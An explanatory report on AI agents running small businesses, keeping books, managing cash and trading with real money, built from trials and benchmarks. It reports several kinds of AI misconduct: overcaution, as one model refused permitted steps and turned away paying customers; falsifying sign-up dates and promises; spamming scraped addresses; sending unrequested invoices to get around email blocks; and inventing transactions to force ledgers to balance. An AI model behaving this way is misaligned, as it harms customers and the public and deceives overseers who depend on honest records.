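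In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, card payments through Stripe, web hosting, a browser and email. The agent running it could create other agents to help, but people could not help. It could not contact strangers to sell to them. It had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and offer something that a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot.

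| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending per business | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $342 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $282 | $256 |

The spending figures come from adding each model's revenue to its losses. Together the businesses lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models, which Andon did not publish.

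Astra ranked first because it spent so little. It spent $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It filed 21 requests for human help, although the rules allowed none. It took the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away people who wanted to pay, including a Santa actor who was available in time.

Fable advertised much more and made all but one of the sales. Neon was the most independent of the three and completed tasks that the others tried to hand to a person. But it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do, and it promised customers things it did not yet have.

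### Two of Fable's businesses

Same Day Funeral Programs sold funeral programmes to families who needed them quickly. It had the highest revenue of the 15 businesses and also the largest loss. Two customers paid a total of $338 and the business lost $503, so it must have spent about $841, or $420 per customer. At the average price of $169, it would have needed five sales to cover that spending.

Rescheck Desk sold builders the energy-code reports they need for permits. It made four sales at $79 each, for a total of $316, and spent about $450, so it lost $134. With the same spending, it would have needed six sales to make a profit.

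All the sales in the trial came through Google Ads. Faisal reports that Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. If Rescheck Desk and the funeral business had increased their sales by the same ratio without spending more, Rescheck Desk would have made about nine sales and a profit of roughly $260, and the funeral business would have nearly broken even. Fable needed to convert about 4.2% of clicks to cover its spending across all five businesses.

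This supports Andon's view that the models are getting close to running a profitable business, but the calculation assumes that extra orders cost nothing to fulfil and leaves out the cost of the model.

### What the ranking measures

An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15 businesses. Andon acknowledges this, and says Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". That is sensible for an investor with bad options, but it isn't evidence that Astra can run a business. Ranking by revenue would put Fable first, but it would also reward agents for making sales at a loss. The vending machine simulation handles inaction better because it charges a daily fee that eventually bankrupts an idle agent.

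The trial also lasted only three days, which is too short for a new website to build up reviews, regular customers or a high search ranking. Even a good agent in Vending-Bench 2 would probably be below its starting balance after three days, since it has to pay for stock before it can sell any. Launching on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year, may have made things harder still, because many large retailers compete for the same advertising space that day.

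Five businesses per model are too few for a reliable ranking. The funeral business accounts for half of Fable's total loss, and without it Fable's average loss would fall from $203 to $128. The $54 gap between Fable and Neon could easily be luck.

There was also no comparison group of 15 people with the same money, rules and deadline. Most people in such a group would probably have lost money too. The 4% conversion rate is a poor substitute if it comes from established businesses, whose customers have more reason to trust them.

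### Earlier trials and the cost of the model

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier trial. The company, which tests AI agents, put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of GutCheck, a simple existing iPhone app, for 24 hours. The agent made some useful changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue. The agent's cash fell by $99.50, but Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447, so most of the loss was presumably the cost of the model.

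Bottleneck Labs reported a later, larger trial in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Seven models each received $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Their only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together they attracted 11 genuine visitors, and most were idle more than half the time, waiting for a timer to restart them.

Unlike the agents in MMM-Bench, these were free to contact strangers, and some sent unwanted emails. Grok 4.5 collected 373 email addresses from an online thread of people looking for work and sent them offers to rewrite their CVs. One recipient complained of getting about three messages a day. Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, offered to check software projects for faults. When email providers blocked its messages, it used Stripe, which delivers invoices by email, to send 50 invoices totalling $12,350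 to people who had not ordered anything. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices.

The agents spent about $360 on their businesses, while the models cost about $2,800 to run, or $400 each. If the agents in MMM-Bench cost as much per hour, counting that expense would more than double every model's average loss. The true figure could be much lower or higher, because a simulated year costs eight times as much with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-6 Sol.

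### Why the simulated profits did not carry over

Fable 5.2 came twelfth in the Vending-Bench 2 simulation but was the only model in the online trial to sell steadily to real customers. This suggests that the two tests require different skills, but it is only one example, because no other model has a score in both.

The biggest difference between running a simulated business and an online one is demand. A simulated vending machine has a location, a familiar product and a formula that generates customers every day, so the agent's job is to buy cheaply, keep the machine full and choose good prices. An agent running an online business first has to find something people want and then persuade them to look at it. Ten of the 15 businesses in MMM-Bench lost more than $100, and five of them made no sales.

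A business that advertises pays for visitors who may not buy anything. Fable's 11 sales at a conversion rate of 1.7% imply about 650 clicks. Its businesses earned roughly $1.08 per click and spent $2.64, counting all their costs. An agent can negotiate a lower price with a supplier but not with an advertising auction, so it has to improve the advert, the website or the product instead. Three days leave little time to learn which of them is at fault.

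Trust probably explains part of the low conversion rate. A family ordering a funeral programme from an unknown website risks $169 and an embarrassing failure on the day, while someone buying a can of cola from a machine risks a couple of dollars and gets the drink at once. Before it turned to invoices, Qwen 3.8 found one way to earn trust, which was to persuade a software developer to recommend its service publicly in exchange for a free check. But a weak offer or a poorly targeted advert would also produce a low conversion rate, and it is impossible to distinguish these causes from the sales figures.

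Real businesses also depend on services designed for people. Opening an account often means accepting a contract or giving a date of birth, which an AI agent doesn't have. Astra refused to accept terms of service, which kept it out of trouble but also ruled out some ways to sell. Neon got further by entering false information, which could get a real company's account closed. The simulation has no such forms, and lying to a simulated supplier has no legal consequences. A model can therefore do well in the simulation with habits that would harm a real business.

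### Has an agent-run business made money?

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month (Mollick, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). Fable considered 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a service that would tell equipment sales representatives which parks and water projects local governments were planning before they invited bids. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments and produced the first issues, a marketing plan and prices.

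Fable then began to set up scheduled tasks and asked whether it could send requests for public records. Mollick told it to make a demonstration instead, because he worried that the business would charge customers for a poor service. Some of the infrastructure the plan relied on did not exist yet. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the work over a semester, and he thinks he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week. Fable estimated its own chance of success at 20–40%. The service never had a paying customer, so the trial is evidence that the model can plan a business but not that it can run one at a profit.

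The best-documented profits are still those of Anthropic's office fridges in the second phase of Project Vend, which had free space and human help. Andon Labs had a wider network of such machines by mid-2025, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven, all in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Andon's staff again helped with ordering and restocking, and the customers worked in the same building, so the agents never had to pay for online ads.

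## Bookkeeping and company cash management

A business with bad accounts can't tell whether it is making money, and it may pay too much tax or too little. Bookkeeping seems well suited to AI agents because it is repetitive, follows written rules and consists mostly of reading documents. But each month's accounts start from the previous month's balances, so a mistake stays in the books until someone finds it.

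### Closing the books

Most companies close their books once a month. In *AI In Accounting*, Lee describes the aim as making a company's internal records match external reality, such as its bank statements and what customers owe. The bookkeeper first records each transaction in two accounts, a method called double entry. A $3,000 rent payment, for example, lowers cash by $3,000 and raises rent expense by the same amount.

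Categorising a transaction means choosing the right account for it, which often takes judgement. A laptop, for example, may be an expense, or an asset whose cost the company spreads over several years. The bookkeeper then reconciles the books with the bank statement, traces each difference to its cause and corrects the entries. Each month's closing balances become the next month's opening balances.

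Suppose a company starts January with $10,000 in the bank. Each month it receives $8,000 from customers and pays $3,000 in rent. In January the bookkeeper enters the rent twice and doesn't fix it. In February the company also pays a supplier $500, and the bookkeeper forgets to enter it.

| | Bank | Books | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| End of January | $15,000 | $12,000 | $3,000 |
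| End of February | $19,500 | $17,000 | $2,500 |

At the end of January, the gap is exactly one rent payment, so the cause is easy to find. A month later, the gap is $2,500, which doesn't match the amount of either mistake.

A bookkeeper in a hurry could invent a customer payment of $2,500. The books would then match the bank balance, and even the total profit for the two months would be correct, at $9,500. But the books would include sales the company never made and three rent payments instead of two, and comparing them with the bank balance would no longer reveal a problem.

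### A year of real accounts

AccountingBench, which the New York research company Penrose published in the summer of 2025, tested models on bookkeeping over many months. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, Penrose used a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared the models' books with a human accountant's.

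The strongest models' figures stayed close to the accountant's in the early months, then diverged as uncorrected errors accumulated. When a balance did not match the bank's, some models forced it to match by adding unrelated transactions or inventing new ones. This is the same problem as with the $2,500 customer payment. It is worse than leaving the discrepancy visible because it removes the evidence a person would need to find the original error.

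Penrose used only one company, and its models are now more than a year old.

### Month-end tasks on 2026 models

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 160 tasks from the month-end close. Mercor, which sells tests and training data for AI models, built the benchmark with Ramp, a finance software company. Accountants with a median of 11 years' experience wrote the tasks, which are set in ten invented companies. An agent receives a short request, has to find the seven or eight files it needs, and submits an answer. A grading model checks the answer against about 14 criteria.

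In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Far fewer answers were completely right. Each model tried every task eight times. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 solved the most tasks at least once, at 21.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved the most tasks all eight times, at 2.6%, or about four tasks. For 93 of the 160 tasks, no model gave a completely right answer in any attempt.

Scores have risen since. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%, which is a tie given the margins of error. Some of the rise may come from Mercor's decision to cut the set to 100 tasks. Mercor still concludes in *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* that agents cannot reliably close the books, because even the best fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

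Benchek and colleagues made the benchmark harder than ordinary bookkeeping by choosing material on which three earlier models had scored badly. But it is also easier in one respect, because each company's accounts are frozen at a single month-end and an agent never has to work with its own mistakes from the month before. A high score would therefore not prove that a model could complete Penrose's full year.

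The leading models are good at finding files and using the software. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures of the top three models. None came from misusing a tool, and 59–79% of each model's failures were reasoning errors. In one, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. A more elaborate scaffold raised scores by only 1.2 points on average.

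In one task, a law firm had paid contract attorneys $23,500 for work on a client's case. The firm had recorded the money as an expense, but it should have recorded an asset because the payment was an advance it could recover. Muse Spark 1.1 was supposed to find this mistake. It found the bills but never opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the cost. The mistake had left both the advances account and the supporting ledger at zero, and the model saw that they matched and reported that the balance needed no correction.

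A bank reconciliation can't catch this error, because the money left the account either way. If the firm recovers the $23,500 the following year, the repayment will look like new income.

*FinBalance* (2026) tested six models on turning sets of business documents into accounting entries and a balance sheet. The best model got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. Scores rose by 30 to 33 points when a conventional accounting program gave the model the difference between each of its balances and the correct one. However, the same feedback made smaller models 13 to 52 points worse at identifying inconsistencies in the documents. Perhaps a model that is given the number it has to reach does less to work out why the documents disagree. Feedback this good is rarely available in a real company, because no program has the correct balance sheet in advance.

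### Tax returns

The calculation on each line of a tax return may also depend on many earlier lines. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a benchmark from the tax software company Column Tax, the leading models often used the wrong tax tables, miscalculated or misjudged whether a taxpayer qualified for a benefit.

In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same cases in autumn 2026. In some runs, the models filled in the returns directly. In others, they translated the official forms and instructions into a computer program that calculated the returns. The models could also test the program on separate example returns with known answers and then repair it. The table gives the share of returns for the 2025 tax year that were correct on every line.

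| Model | Direct | Direct, with web search | Program, first attempt | Program, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | – | 62.5% | 95% |

The repaired programs did much better partly because the model has to get each rule right only once, and ordinary software then does the arithmetic the same way every time. The tests also reveal mistakes while they can still be fixed. Han and colleagues note that the US government's Direct File system cost $16 million and took more than two years to build, so a model that can write reliable tax software would be valuable even if it could not fill in a return by itself.

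A mistake in a program affects everyone the faulty rule applies to. On the 2024 tax forms, GPT-5.5 wrote a wrong formula for the refund line, which made every return with a refund wrong. It calculated 91% of the lines correctly but only 35% of the returns.

A perfect test score doesn't guarantee a perfect program either, because the 51 test returns cover only about 73% of the alternative paths through the rules. Han and colleagues also compared 50 of Claude Opus 5.5's formulas with a reference version. They proved that 43 were equivalent and found cases where the other seven gave different answers. Claude's formula was wrong in six of the seven, and the reference was wrong in the other.

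### Financial analysis and auditing

Financial analysis requires many of the same skills, since analysts have to find numbers in company filings and use them in long calculations. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) has 927 questions at the level of a junior investment banker. In June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.9%, counting partial credit, and no model answered more than about 46% of the questions perfectly. The best models scored over 70% on summarising filings and analysing earnings, but only in the low 20s on building financial models. These results predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

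Two other benchmarks support the same division. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), agents extracted data well but did not reliably produce financial models that a client could use or an auditor could check. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), agents worked much faster than human auditors, but their documents did not consistently support an audit conclusion unless someone gave the agents corrective feedback.

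### A general-purpose model as cash manager

Bookkeepers record payments, while cash managers decide when to make them. In the systems that settle large payments between banks, a payment goes through immediately if the sending bank has enough money at the central bank, and otherwise has to wait. This money, known as liquidity, is expensive because the bank has to pledge assets to obtain it.

In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested how OpenAI's o3 handles this trade-off. Aldasoro works at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, and Desai works at the Bank of Canada. The model had no special training for the job and responded in text to a short description of each situation, so no real money moved.

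In the first scenario, the bank has $10 available and two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment might arrive in the next period. The model held back both small payments in all ten runs. It also did so in every run when the chance of the urgent payment was only 0.5%, and in seven of ten runs when the chance was 0.1%.

Aldasoro and Desai regard this as a stable precautionary motive, but it may also be excessive caution. The description omits the cost of delays. In their third scenario, an ordinary delay costs 1% of the payment and an urgent one 1.5%. At those rates, holding back the two small payments costs 2 cents and failing to send the urgent one costs 15 cents, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of an urgent payment exceeds about 13%.

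In the second scenario, the bank has $10 and two payments waiting, one of $1 and one of $2. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 in the same period and a 50% chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment in the next. In nine runs out of ten, the model sent the $1 payment and held the other. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that this is not fully optimal. If the expected $2 doesn't arrive, the bank can't cover the urgent payment whether it has sent $1 or $2, so the chance of a shortfall is 5% either way. Sending the $1 payment makes the possible shortfall smaller but leaves $2 waiting instead of $1.

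In the third scenario, the model had to decide how much liquidity to buy at the start of the day, at a cost of 1.5%. The bank had to pay $5 in the first period and would probably have to pay an urgent $10 in the second. The bank also had a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each period. The model chose to buy $5 in eight of ten runs and more in the other two.

Five dollars is a good answer at these prices, but the model underestimated the risk of having to borrow. It considered only the case in which both incoming payments fail and put the risk at 0.045%. A single failure is enough to leave the bank short, so the risk is about 1.8%, or 40 times higher. The error did not matter here because a shortfall costs little. With a larger penalty, the same reasoning could lead to a bad decision, and someone who saw only the answer would have no reason to question it.

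Aldasoro and Desai also asked ChatGPT's agent mode, running on GPT-5, to complete an online form with similar questions. One question described a client who normally transfers $1–5 million and suddenly orders several transfers of $50 million. The agent finished the form without help and tended to refer suspicious cases like this one to a person.

Aldasoro and Desai conclude that general-purpose models could automate routine cash management under human oversight. In a later summary, they recommend starting with low-risk work such as non-urgent payments, and testing how several agents interact before any wider use. If every bank's agent waits for the others to pay first, payments could stop. In the journal version, they ask more cautiously whether models "can assist with" these tasks, where the working paper had "can perform".

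The study had no human cash managers for comparison. Each run began in a new chat, so the model never faced the results of its earlier choices, and the descriptions supplied probabilities that a real manager would have to estimate.

### Accountants who work with AI

In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) studied what happens when accountants use AI and remain responsible for the result. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms. The transaction data came from a company that sells AI accounting software.

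WICPA's *AI can cut monthly financial close time by 7.5 days, study finds* (2026) summarises a study in which accountants who used AI finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner and served 55% more clients a week than those who did not. They moved about 8.5% of their time from routine processing to more valuable work, and their reports contained 12% more detail.

These numbers probably overstate the effect of AI, since firms and accountants chose whether to use it, and better-run firms may have adopted it first. Choi and Xie acknowledge this problem in the registration for a further experiment, in which they planned to assign about 300 accountants to work with or without AI.

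The benefits also depended on users' experience. According to Stanford's business school, experienced accountants stepped in when the AI's confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept its answers, even those marked as uncertain, and gained less from using it. CFO Dive reports that 62% of accountants worried about errors.

### Why a reviewer changes the result

Suppose a company has 300 transactions a month and an AI system categorises 95% of them correctly, so 15 are wrong. The system marks 40 transactions as uncertain, including 12 of the 15 errors. At a minute per transaction, an experienced accountant can check those 40 and correct the 12 errors in 40 minutes, leaving three errors. Categorising all 300 by hand would take five hours. If a junior accountant instead approves the 40 without checking them, all 15 errors remain.

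With the same AI accuracy, the books contain 36 errors over a year with careful review and 180 without it. The accountant saves more than four hours a month even though the system could not be trusted to keep the books alone, so Choi and Xie's gains are compatible with the failures in AccountingBench and APEX-Accounting.

Regular review stops errors from carrying forward. If an accountant deletes a duplicate rent payment in January, the system starts February with a correct balance. An agent that works alone for a year carries its errors into each new month, and may cover them up to make the balances match.

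This arrangement works only if the system tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. A confident mistake, such as missing the law firm's $23,500, would not be among the 40 transactions the accountant checks. To find it, a reviewer must know how law firms account for advances and think to look. MIT Sloan asks how firms should prepare for accountants who have never worked without AI. If juniors learned this judgement by doing routine work, firms that automate that work will need another way to train reviewers.

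## AI agents with access to bank and investment accounts

The cash manager in Aldasoro and Desai's study only answered questions about imaginary payments. Since the spring of 2026, several banks and brokers have connected general-purpose models to real accounts, and some let an agent spend or trade without prior approval.

An agent can have one of four levels of access to an account: read-only access to balances and transactions, permission to propose payments or trades for a person to approve, permission to pay without approval within limits the owner sets, or permission to pay from the whole account without approval or limits. A mistake by a read-only agent loses money only if the owner follows its bad advice, whereas an agent with unlimited access can lose the whole balance in one step.

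### What the products allow

ChatGPT can read linked bank and investment accounts but cannot make changes to them. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that users can connect accounts at more than 12,000 institutions, which gives the model access to balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers. OpenAI opened the link to US subscribers on its Pro plan in May and on the cheaper Plus plan in June. On the day the link launched, the company said that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money, which is not a count of linked accounts.

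Joshua Hong (2026) reports in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* that Scalable Capital, a Munich bank with more than a million customers, has let them connect ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to their investment accounts since August. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to outside tools. The assistant can analyse a portfolio and prepare an order, but it cannot make payments or withdraw money, and the customer must approve every trade and savings plan.

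Meow, a San Francisco start-up, offers business bank accounts that an agent can open and run. According to *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), the agent can apply for the account, issue cards, send invoices and request transfers. By default, the agent cannot move money alone. The owner can switch on wires, ordinary bank transfers and card spending separately, and cap each payment and each day's total. Crawford also promises that the owner stays "in the loop" for any movement of funds, so it is unclear how much an agent can pay without approval. Meow says that thousands of businesses use its accounts, but that count includes businesses without agents.

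Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, gives agents the most freedom. In May, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own agent to a separate trading account. The agent can use only the money in that account. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood also introduced a virtual credit card for agents, with a spending limit and an option for the customer to approve each purchase.

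In late September, Robinhood built agents into its app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that all of its roughly 29 million customers can choose an OpenAI or Anthropic model and give it instructions in plain English, such as to check the market every morning and buy when certain conditions hold. Customers can optionally limit the size of trades and require the agent to ask first.

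By then, more than 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts, according to Robinhood (2026). A month later those accounts held more than $250 million, according to the company's earnings call, translated in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, or roughly $1,700 per account, so most customers seem to be risking small sums. Roberts also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day, but that would be 200 per account, so the number probably includes requests for prices and other data.

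None of these products lets an agent spend money freely by default. The agents in Make Me a Million-Bench had more freedom and spent small sums from real bank accounts without approval.

### One payment from instruction to settlement

Suppose the owner of a small design firm asks an agent to pay a contractor's $2,400 invoice from a Meow account. The owner has allowed transfers of up to $5,000 each and $8,000 in total per day.

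1. The agent reads the invoice and works out whom to pay, how much and when.

2. It sends Meow a request for the transfer. The firm's own account number stays hidden from the model.

3. Meow's software compares the request with the owner's settings. If the agent has misread $2,400 as $24,000, the payment stops here.

4. The owner receives a message, for example by text or in Claude, and approves or rejects the payment.

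5. Meow sends the transfer, and the contractor's bank credits the money. At this point the payment has settled.

6. The transaction stays in a log, so the owner can later check what the agent did.

A spending limit stops payments that are too large, but it doesn't stop most other errors. If the agent pays the right amount to the wrong contractor, or pays the same invoice twice, the total stays below the $8,000 limit. The owner can catch both errors at the approval step, but only by comparing the request with the invoice and with earlier payments. An owner who reads only the agent's summary may approve the mistake. Text on a web page can also mislead an agent into doing something its owner didn't want.

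A daily cap slows losses without limiting their total. An agent that wrongly spends $8,000 a day for five days has lost $40,000. Robinhood's separate account does limit the total, because the agent can't refill it. How soon someone notices the losses depends on the log, but the log can't prevent them by itself.

Speed matters because a mistaken transfer is much harder to undo than a mistaken draft, which can be deleted. After a transfer settles, the payer usually needs the cooperation of the recipient or the recipient's bank to get the money back, and the recipient may have already spent it. A completed wire is usually final, though customers can often dispute a card payment.

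Trades have a similar problem. If an agent buys $10,000 of the wrong stock and the price falls 4% before the customer notices, the customer can sell only at a $400 loss.

### Claude against human players

According to Joshua Hong's headline, Claude beat human traders 76% of the time in a test, "but there's a catch". The test comes from *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026), by the investment firm Elm Wealth. In Elm's game, players see a front page of *The Wall Street Journal* a day before publication, with any mention of market moves removed, then bet on whether US shares and 30-year government bonds will rise or fall.

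A game in Elm Wealth's *Crystal Ball Trading Challenge* covers 15 days, one from each year from 2008 to 2022, all from the more volatile half of trading days. Players start with $1 million in play money, can take positions of up to 50 times their wealth, and pay nothing for trading or borrowing.

| Model | Games in which it beat the human | Average final wealth | Average bet on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
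| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% | $2.59 million | 10.8 times wealth |
| GPT-5 | 63% | $1.47 million | 6.9 times wealth |
| Grok 4 Fast | 51% | $0.97 million | 11.9 times wealth |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | $0.49 million | 11.7 times wealth |

The percentages come from about 200 games against visitors to Elm's website, so calling them "human traders" is an overstatement. Only about half of these visitors made a profit, and a fifth went bust. A model that never placed a bet would have kept its $1 million and beaten roughly half of them, a larger share than Gemini beat.

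Claude finished with $2.6 million, about the same as the $2.3 million average for five successful professional traders Elm had invited earlier, including a hedge fund founder and a bank's head of trading.

However, the models took far too much risk. Elm had told them to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor betting all their financial wealth. A bet of 10.8 times wealth loses 54% of the money if the market moves 5% in the wrong direction, and all of it if the market moves 9.3%. US shares have moved by more than 5% on 23 days since 2000, and by more than 9% on seven of them.

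Elm measures the excess with a standard rule, the Merton share. A trader's Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by volatility, the typical size of the swings in returns. Under the rule, the best volatility equals the Sharpe ratio divided by the investor's risk aversion, usually a number between 2 and 4. Claude's Sharpe ratio was about 0.3 per day, so its daily volatility should have been between 7.5% and 15%, but it was 33%.

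Bets that are too large can turn good predictions into losses. A 50% gain followed by a 40% loss averages to a 5% return, but it leaves the investor with 10% less money. Gemini lost half its wealth even though its average daily return was positive.

This weakness is at least partly fixable. All four models could explain how to size bets on a biased coin but did not apply the same reasoning to shares. Elm then told stronger versions to read its book on the subject before playing. Claude Opus 4.7 cut its average bet on shares from 5.2 times wealth to 1.7 times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from losing 47% to gaining 30%, although their predictions did not improve.

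How accurately the models predict is less certain than the 200 games suggest. Elm's detailed results come from ten games on the same 15 days, and the models often bet the same way each time, which leaves about 30 different bets, two for each day. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 61% right, or about 18 of 30, and guessing by coin toss would do at least as well 18% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 got 68% right, or about 20 of 30, which coin tosses would equal or beat 5% of the time.

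The models' training data probably also covered these days. Elm told the models not to use market data and monitored the reasoning of all except Grok, but a model could recall how markets reacted to a famous event without this appearing in its reasoning.

### Contests with real money

In live trading, a model can't rely on memorized prices, because future prices aren't in its training data. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* makes a similar argument for testing models in real markets. Nof1, a US research company, runs Alpha Arena, the best-known live trading contest for AI models.

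In the first Alpha Arena contest, six models each traded $10,000 without human help for 17 days in October and November 2025. They bet on cryptocurrency prices with leverage of up to 20 times. *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (新浪网, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22.3% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 4.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 30.8%, Grok 4 lost 45.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 56.7% and GPT-5 lost 62.7%. Together the accounts lost 28%.

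Qwen made 43 trades, while Gemini made 238 and paid fees on each. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini bet on falling prices more often than the other models, and that Claude rarely did.

Later that November, Nof1 ran four parallel contests, giving each of eight models $10,000 per contest to trade tokens that track US technology shares. One contest had no special conditions, one required strict limits on losses, one let the models see their rivals' results, and one allowed maximum borrowing. After about two weeks, only six of the 32 accounts were in profit, and together the accounts had lost about a third of their money, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026).

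Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% in the contest where it could see its rivals and 12.1% across all four contests. It made 158 trades in the contest it won, while Qwen, the earlier champion, made 1,418 under the same instructions. If every trade had used the whole account and cost 0.03% in fees, Qwen would have lost about 35% to fees and Grok less than 5%.

Nof1 had not started the next season of Alpha Arena by late November 2026, so there are no results for GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2. 新浪网 reports that the research group Flat Circle compared 11 such platforms, and the median model made money on only two. The University of Hong Kong has since run a six-week live trading test that included GPT-5.4, which took little risk and had correspondingly small gains. Models that took more risk did not necessarily earn more, and the university warns against drawing long-term conclusions.

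Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, concludes that handing money to these models does not yet work. He thinks they are good at gathering and summarising information but bad at timing trades, sizing bets and resisting impulsive trades. Elm reached a similar finding with a very different test. But Nof1 also found that small changes in how the instructions were worded could greatly alter how often a model traded and how much it risked, so the instructions may be causing some of these weaknesses.

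### Why a short contest can't identify skill

Luck alone could have produced a winner like Qwen in the first Alpha Arena contest. Suppose six traders have no skill. On average they neither gain nor lose, but luck typically moves each one's result by 20 percentage points in either direction over 17 days. This is a modest assumption, because the contest's real results were spread more widely. Each trader then has about a 13% chance of gaining at least 22%, as Qwen did. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one of the six does so is about 57%.

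A trader whose skill added 1% every 17 days would gain about 24% a year from it, an excellent result for a fund manager. But luck would typically move the result of a single 17-day contest by 20 points, 20 times the effect of skill. The margin of error in the average gain shrinks only with the square root of the number of contests, so it would take (2 × 20 ÷ 1)² = 1,600 contests, or about 75 years of trading, for the average gain to be twice its margin of error. A less volatile strategy with the same skill and swings of 5 points would need 100 contests, or less than five years.

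The models' losses are somewhat better evidence than their wins, because fees reduce a frequent trader's return whatever the market does, and most models have lost money on most platforms. But the results of eight models trading the same shares in the same two weeks are not independent. Nof1 also had no account that bought and held the same assets, which would have shown how much of the loss was due to the market. It plans to add one and to run longer contests.

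Returns from Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts would provide a much larger sample, though customers choose their own models and strategies. The data would be even more useful if it included the same customers' returns when they trade for themselves.

Even good analysis may not make an agent profitable, because an investor can beat the market only at other investors' expense. If millions of people can ask the same model which shares to buy, prices will soon reflect its answers. Elm therefore expects more lasting benefits in decisions such as how much to save or how to divide money between shares and bonds, where one person's good choice doesn't spoil another's.

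### Who bears the losses

Nof1 supplied the money for Alpha Arena and bore the losses of about $17,000 of $60,000 in the first contest and roughly a third of $320,000 in the second. Ordinary customers risk their own money. Robinhood's terms from May make the customer responsible for every order an agent places and for monitoring the account. Robinhood also warns in the terms that an agent may misinterpret instructions and be difficult to stop in real time. But it offers to compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, and to help resolve disputes.

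Those terms covered agents that customers brought from elsewhere, which Robinhood said it did not control or supervise. That argument is weaker for the agents in its own app, because Robinhood selects the models and provides the tools. The company says that hosting an agent isn't financial advice, and it compares acting on the agent's suggestions to taking a tip from a friend or the internet, although the agent can also place the order. Roberts considers the legal liability unclear.

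Regulators have so far emphasized firms' own controls. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, included a section on generative AI in its annual oversight report for the first time in December 2025. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports that FINRA told brokers to develop procedures against invented information and to watch for agents that exceed the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". Intended scope is difficult to judge, because an agent told to "pay the usual suppliers" may have permission to make a payment that its owner never had in mind.

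*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper published by Spain's securities regulator, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity with three ways of asking for stock recommendations. It found recurring failures, including financial misconceptions, outdated information and errors carried from one step to the next. An agent with permission to trade may buy a recommended share before anyone has examined the reasoning, whereas an investor who only reads the recommendation can still reject it.

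Banks may soon face many more disputes over purchases made by AI agents, according to a forecast from the software company SAS quoted in the Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money*. SAS, which sells fraud-detection software to banks, gives the example of an agent that buys a $900 toaster nobody approved.

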